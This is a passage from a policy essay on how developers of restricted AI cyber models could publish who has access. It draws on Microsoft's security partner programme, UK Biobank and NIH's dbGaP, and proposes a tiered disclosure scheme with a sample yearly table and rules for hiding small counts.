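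The list of withheld records is also relevant to whether officials approved individual recipients. The 28 messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, long after the export controls on Anthropic ended. If the government described the messages accurately, clearances continued through the summer, as CNBC's anonymous sources had suggested, and the government has records of the names. None of the descriptions mentions reasons for choosing the recipients, but the request asked for documents identifying the partners, so records of the reasons may exist elsewhere.

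### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft tells security firms in its Active Protections Program (MAPP) about flaws in its products shortly before it releases its monthly security fixes. The firms use the time to build protections for their customers. The same information would also help an attacker, as would a restricted AI model.

Microsoft published basic membership criteria when the programme began in 2008. The current criteria include signing a confidentiality agreement, building protections in-house, not selling tools for attacking networks, and disclosing any duty to report flaws to others. The rules also set out four tiers. Partners in the lowest tier get six hours' notice, those in the next get 24 hours, and experienced partners get five days. The fourth tier, for partners who help test the guidance, is by invitation.

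Microsoft publishes the names of its partners but not their tiers, and it doesn't name refused applicants. An older version of its rules asked applicants whether Microsoft could display their names. The data it shares and the programme's operations stay confidential. After 10 days, partners must report on how useful the information was, and after 30 days, on the protections they built. Microsoft reserves "sole discretion" over membership and can suspend or expel partners that don't meet the requirements.

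The best-known leak came in March 2012, when code for attacking a serious flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop software appeared on a Chinese website days after Microsoft fixed the flaw. The researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised test data from the original report, and the file contained what looked like a Microsoft case number. Microsoft later named a partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, as the source and expelled it. The clues in the file pointed to the programme, and the public list of partners gave outsiders a set of suspects, but they would have needed Microsoft's confidential records to work out which partner was responsible.

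In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time Microsoft's partners were learning of them. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but never publicly confirmed one. It then stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Under the current rules, those firms stay in the lowest tier, whereas the older rules gave every new partner 24 hours' notice.

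Microsoft responded to the suspected leak by narrowing access but kept publishing names. Its list still includes Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, so outsiders can ask whether the rules for them are strict enough. Microsoft's experience is good evidence that a company can name its security partners for many years without having to close the programme. It is weaker evidence about a water company, because Microsoft's partners can advertise their membership and a water company would gain little from that.

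### UK Biobank and dbGaP

UK Biobank, a British charity, gives approved researchers genetic and health data from half a million volunteers. Its website has a searchable list of active projects approved since 2012. Entries such as *Causal relationship between reduced kidney function and cancer risk* give the lead researcher, the institution and a summary for the general public. UK Biobank also lists the applications connected with individual types of data. If one type of data leaked, that list could help narrow the search for the source.

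The list has stayed in use as the database has grown. An early entry in medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a privacy group's reformatted copy of an official register, mentions more than 300 approved applications and 2,700 registered researchers. UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* later reported over 30,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. UK Biobank now counts more than 18,000 papers based on its data or on published findings from it.

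In April 2026, sellers advertised UK Biobank data on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites. The charity traced the data to three research institutions that had received it legitimately, and cut off their access. It presumably relied on more detailed internal records, because the public list of approved projects is probably too long to have identified the three institutions on its own. The public list is more useful for questioning approvals. When the *Observer* newspaper reported in 2023 that insurance businesses had received data, outsiders could look up the projects and judge whether they matched what the charity had told its volunteers.

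The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of genetic studies. For each study, the archive publishes the approved researchers' names, institutions, planned research and approval dates. By the end of 2013, more than 2,000 researchers had used the archive. NIH has also published summaries of how data recipients broke the rules and how the agency responded.

In 2009 a Yale researcher published findings from dbGaP data before an agreed embargo ended. The journal retracted the paper and NIH suspended the researcher's access. The researcher's name was on the paper, but NIH needed a record of the terms to show that publishing it was a breach. In April 2025 NIH closed dbGaP and similar archives to institutions in China and five other countries, which it could do because approvals are tied to institutions. Anthropic, by contrast, had no record of its users' nationalities when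 it received the June order.

A newer British health database, Our Future Health, has 2.8 million participants and an independent board that approves research. Our Future Health promised in *7 new studies are accessing our data* (2026) to announce newly approved studies every month, and the first announcement named the research organisation behind the work. A developer could publish names in similar batches, making it harder to connect a grant of access with something that happened the same day.

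Research databases have two reasons for openness that AI developers often lack. The volunteers who supplied the data have a claim to know who uses it, and most researchers intend to publish their work anyway. The databases are a precedent for routinely naming institutions, but they can't show that it would be safe to name an electricity company with access to a model that writes exploits.

### What each reader would see

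The table shows an illustrative scheme based on these cases. Everyone can see the rules and totals, applicants can see the reasons for decisions on their own applications, and the auditor can see every entry.

| Part of the record | Public | Applicant | Auditor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rules | Current and past versions | The same, plus what its application still lacks | The same, plus fraud checks and staff guidance | The public version; more if the law allows |
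| Recipients' names | Security firms, civilian public bodies and political parties every three months; others six months after access ends | Its own entry | All, immediately | Names needed for a stated legal purpose |
| Access level and safeguards switched off | Totals for each tier | Its own | All | On a legal request |
| Reasons for decisions | Yearly counts for each reason | Its own, in writing, with a second review by someone else | All, with the evidence | On a legal request |
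| Suspensions | Notice within two working days if a whole group loses access | Immediate notice, with the reason | Full entries | Incidents that the law requires developers to report |
| Requests from officials | Number, agency, and how many changed a decision | Whether one affected its case, unless the law forbids telling it | Full entries | Full entries for the legislature's watchdog |
| Activity logs, identity documents and security tests | Nothing | Its own | Samples | Under a court order or similar power |

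The three-month list follows Microsoft's practice for security firms. It includes political parties because of Conner's example, since a name published six months after an election comes too late. The longer delay protects hospitals, utilities and their suppliers while a stolen login would still be useful. Where publishing a name would be dangerous even after the delay, the developer could publish only the sector. The auditor would check the reason and report how many names were withheld.

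The delay would make it harder for applicants to notice unequal treatment. In the hospital example, Pellam complained in April because it had learned that Wardlight had the model. Under this scheme, Wardlight's access would end on 30 June and its name would appear at the end of December. Pellam would still get its own reasons in March, but it would wait more than nine months after that to see Wardlight on the public list. Until then, only the auditor could notice that the manager had asked one company for more proof than the other.

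The government column is deliberately narrow because officials with a complete register could pressure the developer over any name in it. When officials helped choose a recipient, the legislature's watchdog should get the name and the reasons immediately. This rule could cover the 28 withheld messages without making utilities' names public.

### A sample yearly table

These invented figures show a developer's count of the year's applications for access to a restricted cyber model. "Unfinished" applications are those whose applicants gave up or are still waiting.

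| Sector | Applications | Approved | Refused | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cloud suppliers | 210 | 96 | 88 | 26 |
| Banks and insurers | 84 | 41 | 31 | 12 |
| Hospitals and their suppliers | 66 | 22 | 36 | 8 |
| Energy and water | 38 | 17 | 15 | 6 |
| Universities | 57 | 19 | 30 | 8 |
| Air traffic control | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 458 | 197 | 201 | 60 |

The developer approved 46% of software and cloud suppliers but only 33% of applicants from the hospital sector. Suppose it also publishes its reasons for the 36 hospital refusals: 21 applicants repaired flaws too slowly, nine couldn't prove they controlled the code, and six failed for other reasons. Readers could then ask whether the limit on repair times suits hospitals, without knowing who applied.

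The table should also include the number of exceptions, the median waits for small and for large applicants, and the number of second reviews that changed a decision. If small firms waited 31 days and large ones 12, for example, that would support the worry that the process favours companies with compliance staff, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

The developer can't safely publish the last sector row. If only three organisations in its market run air traffic control, each of them can see that all three applied. The one the developer refused can work out that the other two have the model. If those two advertise their access, everyone else can work out who was refused.

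If the developer blanks out the row but publishes the totals, readers can still work out the missing figures. Subtracting the other five sectors' 195 approvals from the total of 197 gives two, and subtracting their 200 refusals from the total of 201 gives one. The developer can instead merge air traffic control with energy and water, which gives a combined row of 41 applications, with 19 approvals, 16 refusals and six unfinished.

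It also needs a rule for which counts are too small to publish. If it hides counts from 1 to 4, the merged table needs no further changes. The US Medicare agency hides counts from 1 to 10 in its health data, and that rule would also hide the three smallest figures in the "Unfinished" column. A minimum count isn't enough when every applicant in a group gets the same answer. If six railway operators applied and the developer refused all six, a reader who knew that a particular operator had applied would also know that it was refused.

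Frequent updates create a similar problem. If a monthly table showed hospital approvals rising from 21 to 22 just after a hospital group reported a cyberattack, readers could guess who had gained access. A yearly table makes such guesses much harder.

Tables that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. In an extreme case, a 2008 genetics study showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile could use a group's summary statistics to work out whether that person was in the group. NIH took such statistics out of public view and didn't reopen most of them until 2018. An access table contains far fewer numbers, but separate breakdowns by sector, country and tier could still single out an Irish hospital supplier with exploit access. Before publishing the breakdowns, the developer should give them all to someone who hasn't seen the register and ask that person to name as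 many recipients as they can.
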